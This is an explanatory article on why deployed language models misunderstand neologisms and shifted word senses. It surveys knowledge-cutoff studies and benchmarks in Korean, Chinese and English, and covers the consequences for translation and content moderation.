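# Keeping deployed language models current with new words and changing usage

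## Why a deployed model falls behind the language

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Its developer stops adding to the collection on some date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, but people keep changing the language after that. They coin words, translate phrases from other languages, give old words new senses, and change their minds about which words are polite. A neologism is a recent word or phrase, or an existing one with a recent meaning. Language drift is the broader, slower change in which words people use, what they mean by them, and what tone the words carry.

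A deployed model answers users with the language of months or years ago. Developers and users can narrow the gap in several ways, from retraining the whole model to pasting a definition in front of a question, and these methods differ considerably in cost and in what they can teach. Researchers have mostly tested them on news facts, such as who won, died or resigned, and much less on words. A method that teaches a model the name of a new prime minister may still fail to teach it a new idiom, so evidence about facts and evidence about words need separate treatment.

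### How a model comes to know a word

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list the developer fixes before training. A common word is usually a single token. A word coined later has no token of its own, so the software splits it into pieces. For example, "doomscrolling" might become "doom", "scroll" and "ing". Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (thousands of them, in a large model) that represents it in the model. The model uses its other weights, which are also numbers, to combine the embeddings of the tokens so far and calculate a probability for every possible next token.

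Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets all these numbers. The model processes a stretch of real text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and, at each position, assigns some probability to the token that in fact came next. The training program computes the average loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The exponential of $L$ is the perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A model that gives every correct token one chance in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better.

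A model can learn a word without a definition. Its knowledge of "doomscrolling" consists of the weight adjustments that made sentences containing the word easier to predict. These adjustments reflect that the word appears near phones, late nights and bad news, and that people resolve to stop doing it. A word that occurs a hundred thousand times in the training text leads to frequent and varied adjustments, while one that occurs forty times leads to only forty small ones, which later text may partly undo.

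After pretraining, developers turn the predictor into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and preferences or rewards. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes both stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says post-training is meant to make the model an effective assistant with suitable values. The developer then fixes the weights and deploys the model. After that, the weights stay the same however many users type a new phrase. The model can still use an explanation that someone places in the prompt (in-context learning), but the explanation does not affect the next conversation unless someone supplies it again.

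Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that language models are models of *varieties* of language, where a variety is a population of texts that share a social background (dialect), a situation (register) or a span of time (period). A model trained only on American English will tend to misread the British "boot" of a car, and by the same reasoning, one trained on text up to 2024 will tend to misread a word whose meaning changed in 2025. Grieve and colleagues propose continuously updating models on contemporary text, chosen to keep the mix of dialects and registers representative. Their argument is theoretical and they ran no experiment, but it explains why a recent crawl would not be enough if it drew on the wrong dialects or registers.

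### The kinds of change, and why a new sense hides

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) sorts 2,505 recent English words and phrases into three types for a test set named NEO-BENCH. Lexical neologisms are new words for new concepts, such as "long covid". Morphological neologisms, such as "doomscrolling", blend or extend existing word parts. Semantic neologisms are existing words that have gained a new sense, such as "ice", which drivers of electric cars use for a petrol or diesel car that occupies a charging space.

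Idioms do not fit neatly into this scheme. "Pig butchering", a kind of investment fraud, came into English from a Mandarin expression, and its meaning can't be worked out from its two ordinary words. A word's tone can also change while what it refers to stays the same. Many people now call themselves "queer", though earlier generations knew the word chiefly as an insult. A model that has learned the word's tone from the wrong period can define it correctly and still use it badly.

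A new form at least looks unfamiliar. It breaks into more tokens than an established word, the model predicts it poorly, and anyone who counts spellings in fresh text can see that something has arrived. A new sense gives none of these signals. The word keeps its token and its embedding, and the old sense has already shaped both through a very large number of examples. An ideal predictor that met an ambiguous word in a context $c$ would weigh each sense $s$ by

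$$P(s \mid c) \propto P(s)\, P(c \mid s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how common the sense was in the training text and $P(c \mid s)$ is how well the context suits it. Suppose the old sense of "ice" was a thousand times as common as the new one. The old reading then wins unless the context is more than a thousand times likelier under the new reading. A complaint about blocked chargers might manage that, while the bare question "What is ice?" has no chance. Real models only approximate this rule, but it makes clear why the literal reading is the default and why it comes out fluently, with no trace of hesitation.

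Zheng and colleagues give the example of an "angel shot", a coded order that tells a bartender the customer is not safe and needs help. When the researchers asked models to define neologisms without any context, one model described the angel shot as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. Both words are old and common, and a "shot" in a bar is usually a drink. Nothing in the spelling marks the phrase as a code, so a reader who did not know its meaning would accept the model's answer.

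The model may have given the cocktail answer because the phrase arose after its cutoff, or because the phrase appeared too rarely in its training text to outweigh mentions of ordinary shots. Zheng and colleagues found that translation systems also did worse on neologisms from before 2020 than on established words, so age is only part of the explanation.

### Where the time goes

Between the first use of a phrase and its correct use by a deployed model lie several delays, which add up.

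Until a new usage is fairly popular, there is little text for a model to learn from. "Angel shot", for example, can spread by word of mouth or through posters long before anyone writes much about it. Some of the text that does exist is in private chats and videos that a web crawler never collects.

The text then has to reach a training collection, and even a recent collection can contain a lot of old writing. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases periodic snapshots of the web. A 2023 snapshot includes a great many pages from earlier years that were still online. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), a study of open training collections, found versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016 in 2023 snapshots. It also reports that Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent snapshots over copyright and stopped collecting them,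 so those snapshots lack a source that often explains new words to a general audience. For a phrase that became popular three months before the cutoff, the collection has only those months of popular use, against decades of older writing.

Training, testing and release take further months, and the developers' documentation gives a rough idea of how many. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specifications page, lists a training data cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, a gap of two to three months. The gap was longer for the previous version, which had a January 2026 cutoff and a 9 June release, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, gives a launch date of 8 September, a little over four months later. Both developers have since released newer versions. Anthropic's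 *Models overview* also lists a June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, so by early December even that model's newest training text was at least five months old.

The last delay comes after release, because a model keeps ageing for as long as people use it. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its most recent training text will be over a year old. Smaller and cheaper models can go longer without being replaced. In September 2026 Anthropic's fastest model was still Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended in February 2025. Its replacement, Haiku 5.5, came in October. A company that ran a high-volume service on the small model that September was about a year and a half behind the language, while users of the large model were a few months behind.

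### Stated and effective cutoffs

These calculations take the stated cutoff at face value, but developers now qualify it. Anthropic publishes both the end date of a model's training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", defined as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Haiku 4.5's data runs to July 2025, five months past its reliable date. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the last months before a cutoff are always thinly covered.

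Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, fourteen months earlier. It does not identify those domains. According to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the warning was current on 2 September 2026, when the knowledge in those domains may have been about nineteen months old.

A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date up to which it shows knowledge of that subject when tested. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent attempt to measure it in *LLMLagBench*. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items dated 2021 to 2025. From these they manually selected 1,713, roughly seven for each week, whose answers nobody could reasonably have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Every model tested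 answered all the questions and was told to admit when it didn't know. A grading model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, the grader agreed closely with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

With the scores in date order, an algorithm searches for abrupt drops. It chooses the number $m$ of breaks, and their dates, so as to minimise

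$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment}_i) + \beta m$$

where $C$ is small when the scores within a segment stay close together and $\beta$ is a charge for each extra break. Without the charge, the algorithm could fit every wobble with a break of its own. The researchers also counted refusals, because post-training can make a model decline questions about events that its pretraining text did cover.

Their results for five models from 2025 show how far the various dates can part company:

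| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer when asked | Breaks in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
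| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

Grok-4's average score stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then collapsed, as one would expect from a stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023 and to 0.05 at the end of 2024, so its stated cutoff marked the end of a long period of partial knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its accuracy ten months before its stated cutoff, yet after that drop it refused only 32 per cent of the questions and attempted the rest. In all five cases, the model's own answer about its cutoff was a poor guide.

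Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early break may mark the boundary between a first round of pretraining and later, more selective updates. That may be true of some models, but in their full results the first break falls in February 2023 for 12 of the 35 models. Those 12 come from nine developers, and it would be odd for all of them to have ended a training phase in the same month. Either the questions become harder around that date or something changed in the public web text that all the developers use. The final drop therefore looks like better evidence about a particular model than the first.

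In 2024, Cheng and colleagues investigated why a model would fit an earlier date than its newest data, using models that are now of historical interest. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, measured each model's perplexity on every version, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best fitted the versions from mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in its training data dated from before 2023, mostly because web crawls contained old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers had survived the cleaning. Models trained on the Pile, an older collection that deliberately included its March 2020 Wikipedia copy three times, showed a clear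 best match at that month. When the developers of one of those models removed the repeats, the best match moved to an earlier date.

The two methods measure different things. A model whose best match is 2019 can still have some knowledge of 2022, whereas a collapse in accuracy means that it has little knowledge of anything after that point. The best match may matter more for vocabulary, since a model trained on text containing a new sense of a word can still default to the old sense if older text dominates. Neither team tested words, though. News of a death or an election result appears in dozens of outlets within a day, while examples of a new sense accumulate over months, largely in informal writing. The effective cutoff is therefore probably earlier for usage than for news, but these experiments don't show by how much.

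### Where a correction can go in

There are four places to intervene when a deployed model wrongly describes the angel shot as a cocktail. A change to the weights or to an embedding persists in every later conversation that uses it. A change to the prompt doesn't alter the model, so it lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying the text.

| Place | What the developer or user does | For "angel shot" |
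|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Trains a new model, or continues training the existing one on newer text or chosen examples | Include recent writing in which people use and explain the phrase |
| Some weights | Edits selected weights, or trains small added matrices and leaves the originals fixed (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) | Train on a few dozen examples, or alter the stored link between the phrase and drinks |
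| One embedding | Adds a token for the phrase and trains only the numbers that represent it | Give "angel shot" a token of its own, separate from "angel" and "shot" |
| The prompt | Places a definition, example sentences or search results before the question | State that the phrase is a coded request for help |

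## How well models know recent words

Whether a model needs any of these corrections depends on how many recent words it already knows. The best count so far is for Korean. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on words from a list of 4,271 Korean neologisms, each dated to the earliest year in which the researchers could find it in use. They used these dates to split each model's results into words from before and after its stated cutoff, or its release month for the nine models whose developers publish no cutoff. Given only the word, the 13 proprietary models correctly defined an average of 34.7 per cent of the earlier words and 11.1 per cent of the later ones. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are small, averaged 11.1 and 1.1 per cent.

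Accuracy drops sharply at the training cutoff, but the more surprising result is that these models could not define about two thirds of the recent words people were already using when the training text ended.

### A test with dates

The definition test used 2,504 words that first appeared in 2020 or later. Each model received ten words at a time and was told to define each in one sentence, writing "don't know" rather than guessing. A second model, always from a different developer, compared the answers with reference definitions and marked them exact, partial or wrong. A human rater marked 150 answers from the benchmark's definition tests and agreed with the second model 89 per cent of the time on whether an answer was exact.

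The percentages above count only exact answers. Of 55 words from after its cutoff, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 defined 11 per cent exactly and another 15 per cent partly. Kim and colleagues may also have lowered scores by running the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting and by not testing the developers' strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Both choices affect words from before and after the cutoff, so they probably don't explain the gap between the two.

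The models behind these averages scored very differently. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 64.9 per cent on words from before its cutoff and 25.8 per cent on words from after it. GPT-5.6 sol scored 57.5 and 19.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40.8 and 11.2 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training text stops in 2021, defined less than 1 per cent of the words.

The later a model's cutoff, the fewer words have appeared since, so the post-cutoff scores of the newest models rest on small samples. There were 590 such words for GPT-4o, but only 82 for GPT-5.6 sol and 72 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a March 2026 cutoff. With 82 words, GPT-5.6 sol's score of 19.5 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points. These samples are large enough to show that recent models know few words that appeared after their cutoffs, but too small to rank the models.

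The proprietary models had learned less about later words than the 11.1 per cent average suggests, because a model can guess some meanings from a word's parts, just as a person who has never seen the Korean word for "highball tribe" can make a fair guess at its meaning. When Kim and colleagues sorted the post-cutoff words by how clearly their parts reveal the meaning, the proprietary models defined 19.5 per cent of the most transparent words and 1.9 per cent of the most opaque. Errors in dating the words don't seem to matter much, since the average stayed between 10 and 13 per cent under several stricter definitions of a "later" word.

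All of these figures concern words that look new. Kim and colleagues left out semantic neologisms, which are old words with new senses, because a search can find when a new spelling first appeared, but nobody can reliably date when a new sense took hold. One of the errors they describe is close to this kind. A model can mistake the "TACO" in "TACO trade", a phrase Korean borrowed from financial English, for the food, when it stands for "Trump always chickens out".

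### Why the last years before a cutoff are thin

All 12 models with a published cutoff did worse on words from their cutoff year than on pre-cutoff words as a whole. The share of cutoff-year words they defined ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and Solar Pro 4, a 2026 model from the Korean company Upstage, defined 1.1 per cent. In a closer analysis of five models, Kim and colleagues found that each defined only 13 to 30 per cent of these words. They suggest that this range holds whatever a model's overall ability, but their fuller results don't really support that.

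The decline starts well before the cutoff year. This table gives the percentage of words that six models defined exactly, for the part of the list that Kim and colleagues collected from the web:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Words from 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 58 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 16 |
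| Solar Pro 4 | February 2026 | 42 | 26 | 18 | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 75 | 74 | 62 | 35 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 65 | 46 | 28 | 23 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 37 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| *Number of words* | | 100 | 68 | 98 | 183 | 153 |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 24 points lower on words from 2022 than on words from 2020, even though 2022 was more than three years before its cutoff. Pandemic vocabulary, which newspapers repeated daily, may have inflated the 2020 scores, but most of the models scored lower still on words from after 2022. This decline looks more gradual than Grok-4's sudden drop on the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the languages and models differ, but it fits the expectation that a model's effective cutoff is earlier for usage than for news.

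Models do worse on the newest words partly because few people had written them down. Kim and colleagues counted the documents containing each word up to the model's cutoff year, in a collection of 12.8 million news articles, comments, chat messages and conversations. The median was 6 documents for words no more than a year old at the cutoff, 7 for words two to four years old, and 14 for words five or more years old. Among words of the same age, models did better on those with more mentions.

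Mentions don't account for everything, however. When Kim and colleagues fitted both factors together for five recent models, they found roughly

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + 3.5\,t + 5.5\,\log m$$

where accuracy is in percentage points, $t$ is the word's age in years at the cutoff, $m$ is the number of mentions and $a$ is a constant. If the logarithm is a natural one, going from 6 documents to 14 adds a little under five points, while five more years of age add more than seventeen.

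It is unclear why age matters so much after controlling for the number of mentions. The count is only a proxy for how often a word appears in the models' real training text, which is far larger and which the researchers couldn't inspect. When a count is noisy, some of the effect of exposure will be attributed to age. Age may also have a real effect. Older words have had time to get into dictionaries, wikis and explanatory articles, and a model probably learns more from a sentence that explains a word than from one that only uses it. Old pages also recur across crawls, so a model may see a single old mention several times.

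Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a second Korean study, *KoNeoBench*. They scored nine models' definitions of 1,785 neologisms that lexicographers had collected from online news between 2020 and 2024. Newer words scored lower fairly consistently across the models. Most of the models came out after most of the words, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the training cutoff alone can't explain the poor results and that the words' rarity probably contributes.

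### Whether a later cutoff helps

Training models on newer text helps them understand recent words, though less predictably than one might expect. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in English in *NewTerm*. They selected 300 terms that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford online dictionaries had added in 2022 and another 300 from 2023, each set divided equally among new words, new phrases and old words with new meanings. They favoured terms whose meaning GPT-4 could not guess from the spelling. GPT-4 then wrote questions that a model could answer only if it understood the term, and human annotators removed about a fifth of them as faulty.

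Across more than twenty models, accuracy fell by over 20 per cent when a model did not understand the new term in the question. Models with later cutoffs had learned some of the terms, but this did not help them with terms further from the cutoff. Models from different developers tended to learn different terms. The dates should be treated with some caution, because dictionaries usually add a word only after it has been in use for a while. A term that Collins added in 2023 may have been in training text for years, and a model that fails on it may have seen it, but too rarely to learn it.

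The Korean results by year suggest that a later cutoff explains only part of the newer models' advantage. GPT-5.6 sol defined 57 per cent of the 2024 words in the table, against 28 per cent for GPT-5 and 8 per cent for GPT-4o. But the newer models also did better on the 2020 words, although all three had cutoffs well after 2020. GPT-4o defined 37 per cent of those words, while the other two defined 65 and 69 per cent. Some of the improvement must therefore come from size or better training.

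A later cutoff can also coincide with a smaller vocabulary. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a cutoff 14 months later than Gemini 3 Flash, yet it defined only 32.9 per cent of its pre-cutoff words, against 64.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On words from 2025, Gemini 3 Flash did somewhat better than Claude Sonnet 5 (35 per cent against 26), although Gemini 3 Flash's training text ended in January of that year. With 183 words, that difference is close to the margin of error. Still, the cutoff date alone is a poor guide to how well a model knows current Korean.

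### Defining a word and choosing it in context

Definition scores vary with the language, the words chosen and how answers are marked. In *CNEO-BENCH*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese neologisms, taken mostly from meme wikis, slang lists and similar websites. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest at 67.74 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 50.89 per cent, and most of the models scored below 40. Three native speakers familiar with internet slang averaged 85.63 per cent on a sample of the same items.

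GPT-5.1's weakness seems to have more to do with Chinese conventions than with dates. It did especially badly on abbreviations made from the romanised spelling of a phrase, such as "yyds" for "forever legendary", scoring 47 per cent to Kimi-K2.5's 77. This fits the view of Grieve and colleagues that a model learns particular varieties of language. In Korean, though, models from local companies had no such advantage over the best foreign ones. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Solar Pro 4 defined 30 per cent of its pre-cutoff words, about half the share that GPT-5.6 sol did.

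Zhao and colleagues did not date their items, and some are old. Chinese speakers have typed "886", which sounds like "bye-bye", for many years. The results therefore show how well models know slang, but not whether a model doesn't know a word because it is too recent or because it is rare online.

Lee and colleagues' definition scores look much higher than either of these, largely because of the marking scheme. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.49 out of 10 from the word alone, and the mean for the nine models was 5.93. The scheme awards three points for dictionary style and two for matching the attitude of the reference definition, so an entirely wrong definition of a neutral word could score five points if it was concise and neutral. The judge, a Gemini model, also gave slightly higher marks than a lexicographer who checked 250 of the definitions.

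Choosing a word is much easier for models than defining it, at least in some tests. Kim and colleagues removed each neologism from a sentence and offered four candidates for the gap. The proprietary models chose correctly 91.1 per cent of the time for words from before the cutoff and 83.3 per cent for later words. Even when a model had failed to define a word, it chose correctly 85.9 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had checked that none of the wrong options fitted the sentence, so a model could often reach the answer by elimination.

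To make elimination harder, Lee and colleagues offered five candidates, one of them a deliberately plausible decoy. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66.16 per cent, whereas GPT-5.4 mini had scored about 90 per cent on the pre-cutoff words of the easier test. Models chose the decoy in most of their errors, which suggests that they usually recognise the general area of meaning a sentence calls for but fail to distinguish between new words with similar meanings. A high score on a multiple-choice vocabulary test is therefore of little value unless the wrong options are also examined.

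### Translating a word and taking it apart

Translation was the first task to draw attention to the problem. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues gave five commercial systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, 100 English sentences containing neologisms to translate into Chinese. The systems translated 34 to 47 per cent of the sentences correctly. When the researchers replaced each neologism with a common word that also suited the sentence, the systems translated 67 to 73 per cent correctly. The replacements weren't synonyms, since new words tend to arise where no exact synonym exists, but changing one word in each sentence accounted for the difference.

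The models are old now, and current ones would very likely do better. What remains useful is a comparison of GPT-4's translations with its knowledge of the same words. Zheng and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could choose each word in context, define it, and confirm that a human definition was right. They then sorted the translations by how many of these three tests it had passed:

| Tests passed | Words | Good translations | Mistranslated or taken literally |
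|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 64 | 34 | 20 |
| Two | 23 | 8 | 9 |
| One or none | 13 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-4 produced a good translation for only 34 of the 64 words it knew by every other measure. Some of those failures were unrelated to the neologism, since the commercial systems also failed on roughly three in ten of the ordinary sentences. The translations of "doomscrolling" suggest why a gap remains. One system's Chinese version described rolling doom, while the human translator wrote of scrolling through negative news. Chinese had no ready equivalent, so a good translation needed a paraphrase, and a model can define the word correctly in English and still fail to produce one.

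Models also have trouble recovering the original form of phrases they can explain. Chinese internet users often respell a phrase with characters or digits that sound similar, and Zhao and colleagues asked models to restore the original. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained that "3Q" imitates the sound of the English "thank you", but gave the ordinary Chinese word for thanks as the original. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly identified "river crab" as a pun on "harmony" and a sly term for censorship, but gave "delete" as the original.

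Models that correctly define a Chinese sound-alike often fail to restore the original phrase. Among the sound-alikes each model defined correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to restore 24 per cent, Kimi-K2.5 28 per cent and Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) 54 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people mostly use such expressions without explaining where they came from, so training text links them to their meaning but seldom to their source. These rates probably overstate the failures slightly, because answers had to match character for character. Kimi-K2.5, for example, was marked wrong for writing "WeChat" in full where the original phrase shortens it.

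Korean raises the same difficulty in another form, because speakers like to build words from single syllables of longer ones. Lee and colleagues asked for the source words of 396 blends and abbreviations. They scored the answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

where $C$ is the share of the true source words that the model found and $P$ is the share of its proposed words that were right. One item, *ohaun*, combines the first syllables of the words for "today", "day" and "exercise". GPT-5.4 proposed "today", "lower body" and "exercise", which gives two thirds on both counts and an $F_1$ of 0.67. Its average over all the items was 0.50, and no other model did better.

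People find this hard too. On a sample of 50 items, ten native speakers who had studied linguistics did significantly better than GPT-5.4, but ten who hadn't studied it did not. Identifying the process that formed a word, such as blending or abbreviation, is a similar skill. The proprietary models tested by Kim and colleagues named the right process for about half the words, and supplying the definition raised that by only three percentage points for pre-cutoff words. These scores don't measure whether a model can use a word, since plenty of speakers use abbreviations they couldn't expand. A word's form does affect learning, though. The same models defined 39 per cent of pre-cutoff noun sequences, whose parts stay whole, and 23 per cent of abbreviations.

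### New senses, tone and idioms

Lee and colleagues also excluded semantic neologisms, again because they are difficult to date, so neither Korean study directly tests knowledge of new senses. The largest recent test of these, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 850 expressions. One example is the Chinese expression for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. Models had to define each expression and, in a separate test, identify which of four sentences used it in the new sense.

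| Model | Defined the new sense (%) | Picked the right sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55 | 96 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 34 | 90 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 19 | 91 |

Zhao and colleagues seem too generous in taking the second column as a sign that current models handle different senses in context well. The prompt stated that three of the sentences used the traditional meaning and one the new meaning. In the fish-farming item, three sentences are about ponds, feeding and farms, and the fourth is about a woman who flirts with several people. A model can find the odd one out without knowing the new sense, which is presumably how Gemma 3 reached 91 per cent on words it mostly could not define.

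The first column may also overstate how well models know these words. The prompt for definitions described every item as a neologism or internet slang, which steers the model away from the ordinary meaning. Users rarely give such a hint. Under the previous section's rule for weighing senses, the hint makes the new sense more likely before the model has seen any context.

This may be why semantic neologisms were about as hard as the other Chinese items but gave the worst results in Zheng and colleagues' English test. Models in that test chose semantic neologisms well in context but defined and translated them correctly less often than any other type, because they fell back on the word's most common meaning. The evidence for English is thin, since only 217 of the 2,505 items were semantic neologisms and each task used a smaller selection. None of these studies measured how often a model falls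 back on the old sense when nothing in the request marks the word as slang, which is what matters most to a user.

Tone has had even less attention. Lee and colleagues' marking scheme deducts two points from a definition that misses mockery, contempt or approval conveyed by the reference definition. But a definition also gets both points when neither it nor the reference expresses any attitude, so a model can score well overall and still be poor at identifying insults. The scheme also covers only how a model describes tone. A model might correctly define a word as derogatory and still use it in a friendly message, and none of these tests would detect that.

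The test sets include idioms, but it is hard to isolate them. Of the 1,456 multiword entries on the list of Kim and colleagues, 1,312 are strings of nouns and only 43 are whole clauses. The test set of Zhao and colleagues comes closer to isolating idioms, with 1,667 fixed expressions, many of them lines from viral videos. For example, people mock a performer with nothing new to offer by saying that a person who has run out of material can always bite a lighter. Kimi-K2.5 explained 68 per cent of these expressions correctly and GPT-5.1 explained 53 per cent. The native speakers explained 78 per cent, their lowest score in any category, so some of these lines are obscure even to people who follow internet culture. The expressions are not dated, so the scores can't show whether models do worse on recent ones.

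The gap in the evidence is even wider for English. Zheng and colleagues used neologisms that emerged around 2020 to 2023, and Deng and colleagues used dictionary updates that end in March 2024. Neither set can be used to test how well a model released in late 2026 handles an English phrase that caught on in 2025.

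## What goes wrong when a model's usage is out of date

A model that can't define a meme usually does no harm, but gaps in its vocabulary start to matter when someone acts on its reading of a text without checking it, for instance when a platform uses it to screen posts. Besides mistranslation, covered in the previous section, the results are abuse that moderation systems miss, requests for help that a chatbot takes literally, outdated words for groups of people, and wrong meanings stated with no sign of doubt. Researchers have measured missed abuse fairly thoroughly, while the case about outdated words still rests mostly on argument.

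### Abuse that moderation misses

People who want to insult others without setting off a filter often use an everyday word. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, a dictionary of 19 such English words, emphasise that these words keep their ordinary meanings. "Snowflake" still refers to snow, so a filter that blocks the word removes posts about the weather, while one that allows it lets the insult through. According to *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), an outdated word list misses new slurs and also flags harmless text.

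A language model should do better than a word list because it can use the rest of the sentence, but it can still mistake a harmful use of a word for a much more common harmless one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tested moderation services and language models on Chinese terms of this kind. They collected 974 terms that look innocent but are used as insults or as cover for illegal, sexual or politically sensitive subjects. They tested each system on 490 toxic sentences containing such terms, 134 sentences in which a new term was harmless and, for comparison, 368 ordinary sentences without new terms.

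| System | Toxic sentences with new terms caught (%) | Accuracy on ordinary sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation service | 0 | 55 |
| Google's Perspective API | 6 | 74 |
| Alibaba Cloud, user-content service | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 62 | 93 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 77 | 93 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 92 |

When the language models make mistakes, they almost always read a harmful sentence as harmless. GPT-4o's scores imply that it passed all 134 harmless sentences, and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged only about four.

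Newer models did better, though many of them are also larger. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B make a fairer comparison because they are similar in size and come from the same developer. Cui and colleagues sorted the terms by whether the older model recognized them. The newer model detected 11 percentage points more of the toxic sentences when the older model recognized the term, and 19 points more when it didn't. Newer training text would produce a larger gain on unfamiliar terms, but so, to some extent, would sorting the terms by what the older model didn't recognize. The test may also be easier than real moderation, because Qwen3-Max drafted the example sentences and may have made the insults plainer than people do.

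The English results are harder to interpret. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and calculated an $F_1$ score for each year. GPT-4o's score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, even though its training text runs to October 2023, after the latest posts. The researchers suggest that models over-rely on older associations, which appear in more text. A model that does this would read "gammon" as ham and miss its newer use as a political insult.

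Most of the fall has a duller explanation. For this task, the score can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2rh}{rh + f(1-h) + h}$$

where $h$ is the share of posts that are hateful, $r$ is the share of hateful posts that the model catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, caught no hateful posts and seems to have labelled everything harmless. Its scores imply that $h$ fell from about 50 per cent in 2017 to 29 per cent in 2022. GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that $r$ was about 0.81 and $f$ about 0.31. If both stay constant, the change in $h$ alone lowers $F_1$ from 0.76 to 0.63. That leaves only 0.03 for changes in language or subject matter to explain.

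In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences from NEO-BENCH. In each pair, one sentence uses a neologism where the other uses an ordinary word. GPT-4o changed its verdict between the two sentences in 9 per cent of the pairs, and six of the 20 models changed theirs in more than 10 per cent. The researchers count every change as an error, but the paired words aren't exact synonyms, so some changes may have been correct.

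In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) studied the slang of children born since 2010. They collected 100 expressions and tested four models, 12 professional moderators, 18 parents and 24 children aged 11 to 14. The tasks were to explain an expression, describe how its meaning varies between settings, and identify harmful uses. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage a player in an online game or mock one.

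| Group or model | Meaning (%) | Context (%) | Harmful uses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

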